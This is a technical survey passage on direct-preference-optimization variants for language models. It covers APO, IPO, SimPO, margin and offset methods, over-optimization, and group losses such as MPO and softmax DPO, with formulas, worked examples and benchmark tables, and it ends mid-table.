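APO-zero, meant for data better than the model's outputs, pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. APO-down, meant for data worse than the model's outputs, lowers both responses but the rejected one more. All the pushes are proportional to $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the relevant reward or margin. This factor is largest at zero and shrinks in both directions, so a response that has already moved far gets little further push. APO-zero doesn't guarantee that the chosen response rises at first, because its two pushes start equal. The chosen response recovers as the rejected response's reward moves away from zero and the push on the rejected response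 weakens.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. Two contained answers that a judge had ranked, from other models in one case and from Llama itself in the other. In the remaining two, Llama's own answer was the rejected one, and GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen answer by either lightly revising Llama's or writing a new one. The test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, in its June and August 2024 versions. The table shows the change in score, averaged over 18 checkpoints from each run, with the June figure first:

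| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | −0.74 / +2.85 | −1.99 / +1.26 | +0.64 / +3.52 |
| Llama's own answers | +0.56 / +2.71 | +0.02 / +2.19 | +1.60 / +3.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | −1.68 / +2.77 | +2.93 / +4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer | −6.94 / −4.40 | −2.72 / −12.02 | −12.51 / +0.16 |

The first and third rows fit the theory. APO-down was best when most chosen responses came from weaker models, and APO-zero was best when a stronger model had improved Llama's answers. The fourth row doesn't fit, because APO-zero lowered the score on both versions of the test even though the chosen answers were again better than Llama's. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the scores by 0.49 and 2.73 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the drop to the many irrelevant differences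 between the two answers in each pair, which a contrastive loss can exploit.

Their best-known figure is a gain of 7.65 points for APO-zero on the revised answers, compared with 0.55 for DPO. Both numbers come from the best of 18 checkpoints on the June version. On the August version, which has different questions, the gains are 5.95 and 5.05, so most of the gap disappears. APO takes no more computing than DPO, but someone has to judge beforehand whether the data are better than the model's own outputs. Because this can vary within a dataset, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose the APO variant for each pair.

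### Limiting the responses that gain

All of these methods act only on the two responses in the pair. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a third, the reference model's greedy response $y_g$, which it writes by always choosing the most likely next token. This is a natural place for displaced probability to collect, since the squeezing effect favors responses that are already likely. The method keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty, for example

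$$-\frac{1}{|y_g|}\sum_t \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_{g,t}\mid x, y_{g,<t})\big),$$

which grows as the policy becomes certain of those tokens. A gate that depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities controls when the penalty applies. (The paper abbreviates the method to DPOP, which is also the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive.) Training needs one extra generated response per prompt, and the penalty could do harm where the greedy response is a good one.

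The table lists what each method controls:

| Method | What it controls | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient rescaling | Ratio of the two pushes, from measured gradients | Kept from falling, no target | Kept from rising, no target |
| DPO-Shift | Ratio of the two pushes, at a fixed value | No target | Weaker push than in DPO |
| NCA | Each reward separately | Target of ln 2 | No lower limit |
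| DPO-Positive | Chosen reward, when negative | Penalty below its starting level | As in DPO |
| NLL term | Chosen log-probability, always | Constant upward push | As in DPO, but can rise through overlap |
| BPO | Ratio of the two rewards | Rises by $k$ for each unit the rejected reward falls | Falls in step with the chosen reward's rise |
| C2-DPO | Sum of the log-ratios or of the probabilities | Balances the rejected response's fall | Balances the chosen response's rise |
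| APO-zero | Direction of each reward | Up | Down |
| APO-down | Direction of each reward | Down | Down further |
| Greedy-response penalty | Probability of a third response | As in DPO | As in DPO |

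## Choosing how large the margin should be

Several methods set a target for the margin between the two implicit rewards, either the same for all pairs or specific to each pair, instead of letting it widen endlessly as DPO does. They don't constrain the levels of the rewards, so both responses can still lose probability together.

### One target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to avoid DPO's infinite optimal margin on pairs whose labels all agree. IPO maximizes the chance of winning a comparison instead of a reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective, here with β for the strength of the penalty:

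$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much a policy can gain by moving away from the reference model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{p/\beta}$, up to a constant, where $p$ is the response's chance of beating a random response from the data. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally common in the data, and one always beats the other. Counting a comparison with itself as a 50% chance, the better response wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal log-ratio margin is 0.5/β. With $a$ and $b$ again for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the IPO loss is the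 squared distance from that target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(a-b-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats. If annotators split 80 to 20, four fifths of the labels have a target of +5 and one fifth have a target of −5, so the loss is lowest at the average, 3 nats. DPO's loss is lowest at about 14 nats for the same split.

A β that suits DPO can't simply be reused in IPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that the gradient of the IPO loss at a margin of zero is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first updates larger. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the size of this gradient from 10 to 100 in IPO, but reduces it from 0.05 to 0.005 in DPO. Optimizers such as Adam cancel much of a uniform change in gradient scale, but IPO's target margin also rises, from 5 nats to 50.

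The IPO target is relative to the reference model, so a policy can reach it and still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a policy that reaches the target has a log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses equal to the reference model's gap plus 1/(2β). If the rejected response's log-probability is 8 nats higher than the chosen one's under the reference model, it is still 3 nats higher under a policy with zero IPO loss at β = 0.1.

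### A threshold in the logistic loss

*SimPO* puts a fixed margin γ inside the logistic loss. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_w-\beta\,\ell_l-\gamma\big).$$

Training keeps pushing the reward gap wider after it reaches γ, even though γ is usually called a target margin. When the gap equals γ, the gradient weight is 0.5, the same as DPO's weight at a margin of zero. Above γ, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, and the loss never pushes the gap back down. IPO's loss does push the margin back down as soon as it exceeds the target.

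In the *SimPO* experiments, a wider margin helped only up to a point. As the margin γ increased, the trained model ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-likelihood of chosen responses, and the model eventually degenerated.

The best γ may also depend on the data. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on two kinds of pairs. Raising γ from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2% on pairs with a narrow reward gap, but raised it slightly, from 30.2% to 31.5%, on pairs with a wide gap. They conclude that narrow-gap data need a smaller γ, but they used β = 2 for the narrow gaps and β = 10 for the wide ones. Because the threshold in nats per token is γ/β, it ran from 0.5 to 3 on the narrow-gap pairs and only from 0.1 to 0.6 on the wide-gap pairs. With a threshold of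 3 nats, training pushes the model to make the chosen response's tokens typically 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, which could ruin a model on any data.

### Margins that follow the ratings

Neither IPO nor SimPO distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from DPO's margin $m$ that grows with the difference $d$ between the two responses' scores. In their main version the offset is $\ln d$, so the loss becomes

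$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m-\ln d) = \log\big(1+d\,e^{-m}\big).$$

At the start of training, when $m=0$, a pair's gradient weight is $d/(1+d)$.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and trains the margin to match the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives the two responses, by minimizing a distance between the margin and that difference. With a squared distance, the optimal log-ratio margin is the score difference divided by β. The optimal RLHF policy has exactly this margin, because the normalizer cancels in the difference. The method avoids the conflict in Cal-DPO's separate targets, but it needs numerical rewards on a meaningful scale.

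Take two pairs, one with ratings of 9 and 8 and the other with ratings of 9 and 2. With β = 0.1, and with the ratings used directly as rewards, the four methods ask for the following log-ratio margins:

| Method | Ratings 9 and 8 | Ratings 9 and 2 | Push past that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No target, starting weight 0.5 | No target, starting weight 0.5 | Fades but never stops |
| IPO | 5 nats | 5 nats | Reverses |
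| DPO with an offset | Threshold of 0 nats, starting weight 0.5 | Threshold of 19.5 nats, starting weight 0.875 | Fades but never stops |
| Reward matching | 10 nats | 70 nats | Reverses |

The offset is ln 1 = 0 for the close pair, so its loss is ordinary DPO, and ln 7 ≈ 1.95 for the lopsided pair. Once both pairs have a log-ratio margin of 30 nats, DPO gives each a weight of 0.05, while the offset loss still gives the lopsided pair 0.26. At that margin, reward matching would push the close pair back together and the lopsided pair further apart.

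The logarithm makes the offset depend on the units of the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same two pairs would differ by 0.1 and 0.7, and both offsets would be negative (−2.3 and −0.36). A negative offset means the model has to separate the two responses less than under DPO. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, rewards ranged from 0 to 2, so the offset could never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Two reviews whose rewards differed by 0.01 would start with a weight of only 0.01. In this experiment, the method worked largely by giving near-ties very little weight.

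The offset method did better than DPO, at least on small datasets. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained with 14 values of β, and each model was sampled twice to find the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence. The offset method produced all of the best runs with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all with 10,000. In a second experiment, on toxicity, DPO barely improved GPT-Neo with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset method cut toxicity almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched it. Replacing $\ln d$ with the plain difference gave similar sentiment scores but required a KL divergence of about 1 instead of 0.4.

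The summarization results are weaker. Using human ratings on a seven-point scale, Amini and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures. The offset method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is clearly above an even split.

### A margin without units

ξ-DPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, tries to make the margin comparable across datasets. Their complaint about SimPO is that β and γ are hard to tune together, since β does more than scale the reward. Leaving γ aside, a pair whose per-token gap is already 0.5 gets a push of 0.38 at β = 5 but only 0.07 at β = 10. A pair with a gap of −0.5 gets 4.6 and 9.9. Raising β thus filters out pairs that the model already separates well and puts more weight on those it orders wrongly, and the net effect depends on how many of each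 the dataset contains.

Their solution is to divide the gap by the sum of the two average log-probabilities:

$$m_\xi = \frac{\ell_w-\ell_l}{|\ell_w+\ell_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\xi-m_\xi\big)^2.$$

Any β in the rewards would cancel out of the ratio, which always lies between −1 and 1. Average log-probabilities of −0.6 and −1.0 give a ratio of 0.25, as do −1.5 and −2.5. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so dividing by it doesn't change the direction of each pair's gradient. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones nearly to zero, which removes most of the gradient once a pair has passed ξ.

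ξ is set to a high percentile of the ratio, computed over all training pairs under the starting model. The percentile is the 95th for data labeled by a strong reward model, which can rank responses of similar quality, and the 99.9th for data labeled by a weaker one. The resulting values on four datasets were 0.28, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.9, so ξ varies widely between datasets. At ξ = 0.35, the rejected response's average log-probability should be about twice as negative as the chosen one's. At 0.9, it should be 19 times as negative, which few pairs could reach, so the loss hardly has a stopping point.

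Fan and colleagues report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that adjusts γ for each pair with the help of a reference model:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.2 | 35.9 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Same, pairs from a stronger reward model | 51.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
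| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 70.4 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points. Against AlphaDPO it won three times out of four, by at most 2 points, and the table has no error bars. The better case for ξ-DPO is convenience. Moving the percentile between 90 and 95 on one dataset, or between 97 and 99.9 on another, changed the win rate by about a point.

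In the setting with the stronger reward model, removing LeakyReLU, which turns the loss into a plain squared error, cut the win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%. Fan and colleagues explain that a squared error pulls pairs whose margin exceeds the target back toward it, making the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely. But IPO does the same and reached 40.6% from the same starting model, so this pull alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

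### Allowing for uncertainty

A margin based on ratings assumes that a given rating gap means the same thing for every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relax this assumption. Their main dataset, HelpSteer3, records how strongly human annotators preferred the chosen response, on a scale $k$ from 1 to 3. They use this number as the required margin, which at their β of 0.05 means a log-ratio margin of 20, 40 or 60 nats. They then add a scale $q$ for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, in one of two places:

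$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m}{q}-k\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m-k}{q}\Big).$$

Suppose $k=2$ and the prompt is uncertain, with $q=2$. The version on the left raises the threshold from 2 to 4. The version on the right keeps the threshold at 2 but makes the loss less sensitive to the margin's distance from it.

To learn the scale, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and train five auxiliary models, each on four of them. Each pair's margin comes from the model that was not trained on its prompt. A small network then learns to predict the scale from features of the prompt, with larger values where these held-out margins fall short of the preference strength annotators stated. The network stays frozen while the final policy trains. A third version also divides each log-ratio by the response's length.

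The table shows win rates against a DPO model on 800 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals. A reward model served as the judge.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from strength labels, no scale | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| DPO with an offset | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| Scale on the reward gap only | 56.9% (53.6–60.3) | 53.3% (49.9–56.7) |
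| Scale on the gap and the margin | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| Same, with length normalization | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

Using the strength labels alone helped little. On the small model, a margin based on them was no better than DPO, and the offset method's intervals include 50% for both models. On the 8B model, the learned scale added only a point until Khorasani and colleagues combined it with length normalization. Length normalization with a constant scale scored 56.6% (53.1–60.0), and the full method won 57.7% of direct comparisons with that version (54.3–61.0). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method's length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the constant scale, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

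These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test prompts. Each main result comes from one training run, and another run could differ by more than the intervals suggest. The full method also requires much more training than DPO. For the 8B model, the five auxiliary models took 1,133 updates in total, while the final policy and the DPO baseline took 150 each.

Khorasani and colleagues varied the margin coefficient, which multiplies $k$, on a related dataset with 224 test prompts. They used the version with the scale on both terms and no length normalization. Its win rate against DPO was 54.5% (48.2–60.7) with a coefficient of 0.5, 60.3% (54.0–66.5) with 1 and 54.2% (47.5–60.5) with 1.5. The intervals overlap so much that the peak at 1 may be due to chance. It may also be partly because they had fitted the scale with a coefficient of 1 and didn't refit it for the other values.

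It is doubtful whether $q$ measures uncertainty in the labels, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that it does. A prompt can get a large scale because annotators disagree, the task is hard, or the auxiliary models are poor. In an earlier version, they trained the network to predict how much annotators disagreed. Its predictions correlated with actual disagreement at only 0.015 on held-out prompts, yet the resulting policy beat DPO in 56% of 400 comparisons.

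### Filtering pairs by margin

A rating gap can also determine which pairs are used for training. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, using Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeats DPO on fresh responses. In each of three rounds, the current model writes five responses per prompt, GPT-4o rates these and one response of its own from 0 to 6, and a filter keeps pairs whose ratings differ by at least a minimum margin. In theory, the method should use a soft target, the estimated probability that one response is preferred. Large rating gaps are meant to justify rounding that probability up to 1, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

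They tried minimum margins from 1 to 5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 31.7% before training:

| Minimum margin | Pairs kept | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

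The win rate varied by only 2.4 points, although the strictest filter discarded nearly 99% of the pairs that the loosest one kept. Each setting had a single run, and the sampling error of a raw win rate on this benchmark is up to 1.9 points, so a different margin could easily be the best. The filter also changed the number of updates and the mix of responses, so the results can't separate the effect of wide gaps from the effect of less data.

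This result is little evidence about margins in the loss, because the DPO loss does not use the ratings. Every pair that passes the filter starts with a weight of 0.5, whether its rating gap is 2 or 6. With an offset, those pairs would start at 0.67 and 0.86, and training would keep separating the responses in the second pair for longer. The sweep does suggest that a small set of pairs with large gaps can work about as well as a large mixed set, at least when GPT-4o is both the rater and the judge.

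### When the scores are wrong

Rating errors do more damage under some methods than others. Suppose that, in the pair rated 9 and 2, the response rated 2 is actually better. With β = 0.1, IPO would stop after moving the pair 5 nats in the wrong direction, while reward matching would have a target of 70. DPO would have no stopping point, but at 30 nats its push would be a fifth of the offset method's. However, IPO pushes hardest when the policy strongly disagrees with a label. If the policy already favors the better response by 30 nats, IPO's push is seven times its starting strength, while DPO's push can never more than double.

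A one-point rating error can erase the difference between 9 and 8 but hardly changes the offset for 9 and 2. An offset based on the logarithm of the rating difference gives little weight to pairs whose ratings differ by less than a point. Mean ratings of 4.8 and 4.6, for example, would give a starting weight of 0.17. Offsets should therefore help when most errors are on near-ties and do harm when a reward model is confidently wrong.

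Confident errors are a particular danger when developers select the most informative pairs. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) selects pairs by how far the current model's preferences are from those of an aligned model, which it estimates with a reward model. The largest discrepancies may be mistakes by the language model, which training should fix. They may also be mistakes by the reward model, which scored a wrong answer higher when the language model had ranked the answers correctly. The paper therefore adds a correction for reward noise, so that selection doesn't concentrate on bad labels.

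Tsai and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were responses, or numbered them inconsistently. Its own answer was always last in the list, so any position bias would consistently affect that answer. Because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly, Tsai and colleagues accepted a one-point gap, instead of the usual two, when the trained model's response scored higher than GPT-4o's.

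### Over-optimization

Even with honest labels, reward estimates are unreliable for responses that the data hardly cover. In over-optimization, training exploits these estimates to keep improving the loss while the model's answers get worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, observed this in every model they trained with DPO. The win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest didn't select the best model. In their view, bounded losses such as IPO's sometimes work but offer no guarantee.

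PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small set of added weights on each. Its loss adds a positive number λ to the margin in DPO's loss, whereas Amini and colleagues subtract an offset. Adding λ makes a smaller margin sufficient, especially where there is little evidence. In the theory, λ is 1.10 for a response that won three of four comparisons but only 0.02 for one that won 300 of 400. To generate text, PEPO corrects for each resulting model's overall level, gives each response the lowest corrected probability from any of the models, and then rescales. A response therefore stays improbable if only one model gives it a high probability.

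Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose responses the dataset covers well. DPO's corresponding guarantee requires the data to cover every possible policy. Earlier methods with similar guarantees required the distribution that produced the responses, which isn't available for a dataset like UltraFeedback.

The proof applies only when prompts and responses form a finite table, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For text, that number is enormous. Even with only 100 prompts, 1,000 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem would require 75 models, whereas the experiments used two or three. The large experiments also combined the models token by token, which only approximates the rule in the theorem.

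In practice, PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off instead of falling. Its best win rates against the starting model were 76.1% for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, with standard errors below 2 points. χ²PO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily, reached at most 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with a supervised loss reached 69.7% and 72.4%. PEPO generates text more slowly because several models have to score each token. It also doesn't produce a single trained model, so it can only be the last stage of training.

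## Losses that compare groups of responses

Targets and offsets change how far apart two responses should be, but using only one pair per prompt still leaves out most of the data in a dataset like UltraFeedback. Group losses use more of it by dividing the responses to a prompt into a set $P$ of preferred responses and a set $N$ of dispreferred ones. They treat every response in $P$ as better than every response in $N$, and don't rank the responses within either set.

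Researchers form these sets in different ways. *SWEPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) splits the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at their mean rating. Scores of 4.8, 4.6, 3.0 and 1.5 have a mean of about 3.5, so the first two responses go into $P$. Because the split is relative, scores of 4.8, 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4 would put two good responses into $N$. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) puts the responses that a reward model scored highest into $P$ and the lowest into $N$, then discards the scores. For mathematics problems, it splits solutions by whether the final answer is correct, so one set can be much larger than the other.

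"Group" here means several responses to one prompt. In some other alignment methods, the word refers to groups of people whose preferences differ, and the methods try to treat those groups fairly. Group losses don't address fairness between groups of people, since they contain no information about whose preferences the labels record.

### Picking one response from the group

The best-known group loss is multi-preference optimization (MPO). Gupta and colleagues first released it as SWEPO, a method for "group contrastive alignment" that also weighted responses by their ratings, and later named the unweighted version MPO.

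MPO assumes that someone looks at all the responses and picks one, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its implicit reward. Write $\hat r_i$ for the implicit reward of response $i$, and add up the exponentials in each set:

$$A = \sum_{i\in P} e^{\hat r_i}, \qquad B = \sum_{j\in N} e^{\hat r_j}.$$

The pick comes from $P$ with probability $A/(A+B)$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

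$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log\frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If each set contains one response, the fraction is $e^{\hat r_w}/(e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l})$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{\hat r_w}$ turns it into $\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$, which gives the DPO loss.

For larger sets, the same step gives $-\log\sigma(\log A-\log B)$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a soft version of the maximum (for rewards of 5 and 0, it is 5.007). MPO therefore applies DPO to the soft maximum of each set, and its loss is small once the best preferred response has a much higher reward than the best dispreferred one.

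### Averages, pairs and one against all

Leng and colleagues compare MPO with three other group losses. In these formulas, $P$ has $k$ members and $N$ has $n$.

The mean-margin loss replaces the two soft maxima with the average reward in each set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = -\log\sigma(\bar r_P-\bar r_N).$$

The all-pairs loss is the average DPO loss over every combination of a preferred and a dispreferred response:

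$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N} -\log\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j).$$

The softmax loss compares each preferred response with the whole of $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = \frac1k\sum_{i\in P}-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+B}.$$

This last loss comes from recommender systems. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained a language model to name the film, book or musician that a user would choose next. Each prompt had one right answer and several wrong ones picked at random. They called their version S-DPO. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same loss for models that handle images as well as text. Leng and colleagues extended the loss to several preferred responses by averaging. With one preferred response, the softmax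 loss and MPO are identical. With one preferred and one rejected response, all four losses reduce to DPO.

Adding up DPO losses over every pair of preferred and dispreferred responses takes little extra computation once the model has scored each response, because the comparisons can reuse those scores. One argument against this approach is that $k$ preferred and $k$ dispreferred responses make $k^2$ pairs. This matters if each pair is a separate training example, since the model then has to process the same responses repeatedly. For example, one preferred and three dispreferred responses make three pairs, so the model processes six responses instead of four.

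### Which response gets the push

The losses differ mainly in how they divide the training signal within each set. The table gives the push on a response, which is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that response's implicit reward:

| Loss | Upward push on preferred response $i$ | Downward push on dispreferred response $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | $\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{A}\cdot\frac{B}{A+B}$ | $\frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{A+B}$ |
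| Mean-margin | $\frac{1}{k}\,\sigma(\bar r_N-\bar r_P)$ | $\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma(\bar r_N-\bar r_P)$ |
| All-pairs | $\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j\in N}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_i)$ | $\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i\in P}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_i)$ |
| Softmax | $\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{B}{e^{\hat r_i}+B}$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in P}\frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{e^{\hat r_i}+B}$ |

MPO's total upward push on the preferred responses is the probability of picking from the wrong set, $B/(A+B)$. MPO divides this push among them in proportion to $e^{\hat r_i}$, so the preferred response with the highest reward gets the largest share. By contrast, under the all-pairs and softmax losses, a preferred response with a higher reward gets a smaller push.

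Suppose the preferred responses have implicit rewards of 1.0 and 0.0, and the dispreferred ones have 0.5 and −0.5. One pair is in the wrong order, since 0.0 is below 0.5. The pushes are as follows, with a plus sign for upward:

| Loss | Preferred, 1.0 | Preferred, 0.0 | Dispreferred, 0.5 | Dispreferred, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | +0.276 | +0.102 | −0.276 | −0.102 |
| Mean-margin | +0.189 | +0.189 | −0.189 | −0.189 |
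| All-pairs | +0.140 | +0.250 | −0.250 | −0.140 |
| Softmax | +0.227 | +0.346 | −0.419 | −0.154 |

The gradients have the opposite sign, so MPO's gradients on the preferred responses are −0.276 and −0.102. MPO's gradient is largest in magnitude on the preferred response with the higher reward, while the all-pairs gradient is largest on the one with the lower reward. Among the dispreferred responses, every loss except the mean-margin one has its largest gradient on the response with the higher reward. Chen, Tan and colleagues consider this an advantage of the softmax loss, because training most needs to correct wrong answers that are plausible under the model.

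MPO favors the leader more and more as training continues. If each reward could move independently and training took very small steps, $e^{-\hat r_i}$ would fall by equal amounts for both preferred responses. It would reach zero first for the leader, whose reward would grow without limit, while the other preferred response's reward would never rise above 0.46. That reward would still end up above those of both dispreferred responses, which keep falling. The gap between the preferred responses would stay at 1.0 under the mean-margin loss and shrink toward zero under all-pairs.

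Two extreme cases show what each loss fails to capture. In the first, one preferred response is far above the other three responses, but the other preferred response is below both dispreferred ones. In the second, a dispreferred response is above both preferred ones.

| Loss | Preferred 12 and −2, dispreferred 0 and 0 | Preferred 5 and 5, dispreferred 6 and −6 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.00001 | 0.86 |
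| Mean-margin | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| All-pairs | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Softmax | 1.38 | 1.31 |

MPO's loss is almost zero in the first case, so training would barely change the reward of the preferred response that is behind. The mean-margin loss is almost zero in both cases because an extreme reward can offset a mistake elsewhere in the set.

### Diversity and wrong labels

A model trained with MPO may settle on one of several good answers, while the all-pairs and softmax losses should keep more of them probable. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding. The difference matters more when a prompt has many acceptable answers, as in creative writing, than when the preferred responses are all derivations of the same result. However, the implicit reward is relative to the reference model, so the response with the highest reward isn't necessarily the one the policy is most likely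 to write.

Label errors can favor either approach. Suppose a bad response is in $P$ by mistake. If its reward is lower than those of the other preferred responses, all-pairs would push it up hardest, while MPO would barely push it up. But if it has the highest reward in $P$, MPO would reinforce the error. If a good response is in $N$ by mistake and the policy already favors it, MPO pushes it down hardest, as the all-pairs and softmax losses do.

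These differences are small early in training. All rewards start at zero, so if the two sets are the same size, MPO, mean-margin and all-pairs start with the same pushes. The softmax loss starts with larger pushes (a third instead of a quarter for two responses per side). The losses diverge as the rewards spread out, which takes longer when β is small. Gupta and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments, so the gap of 1.0 in the example would require log-ratios 100 nats apart. At that β, two preferred responses whose log-ratios differ by 20 nats would get MPO pushes that differ by only 22%.

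The losses differ from the start of training when the sets of correct and wrong responses differ in size. If one of eight solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, the initial probability of picking a wrong one is 7/8, which is also MPO's total upward push. If seven are correct, it is 1/8. The mean-margin and all-pairs losses start with a total of 1/2 in both cases, while the softmax loss starts with 7/8 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. MPO therefore gives more weight to problems that the model usually gets wrong.

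### What the labels imply

The labels imply that every preferred response beats every dispreferred one, but MPO models only the probability that the single best response is a preferred one.

The Plackett-Luce model, which Rafailov and colleagues used for complete rankings, can express the full claim. It builds a ranking one pick at a time, applying MPO's choice model to the remaining responses at each step. The labels don't give the order within $P$, so the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all orders that put $P$ ahead of $N$. The order within $N$ doesn't affect it. In the example, the probability that the preferred response with reward 1.0 comes first and the one with reward 0.0 comes second is 0.140, and the probability of the reverse order is 0.091, so the labels have a total probability of 23%.

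Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, derive this likelihood for recommender systems, where a user may like dozens of items. The number of orders is $k!$, which is 40,320 for eight preferred responses. An equivalent formula has $2^k$ terms. They rule out using the exact likelihood for training even when $k$ is moderate, and replace it with a simpler loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}} = -\sum_{i\in P}\hat r_i + k\log(A+B).$$

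Up to a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability that $k$ independent picks from the whole group produce each preferred response exactly once. With the constant included, it is an upper bound on the exact Plackett-Luce loss and exceeds it by at most $(k-1)\log(1+A/B)$. This maximum gap grows as successful training makes $A$ much larger than $B$, so Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing dispreferred items to which the model assigns fairly high probability, which keeps $B$ from becoming negligible.

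The exact likelihood looks more practical than they suggest for the small groups common in language-model training. With eight preferred responses it has 256 terms, which take very little computation compared with running a language model on 16 responses.

The table shows the probability that each approach assigns to the labels in the four-response example:

| Approach | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
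| MPO | The first pick is a preferred response | 62% |
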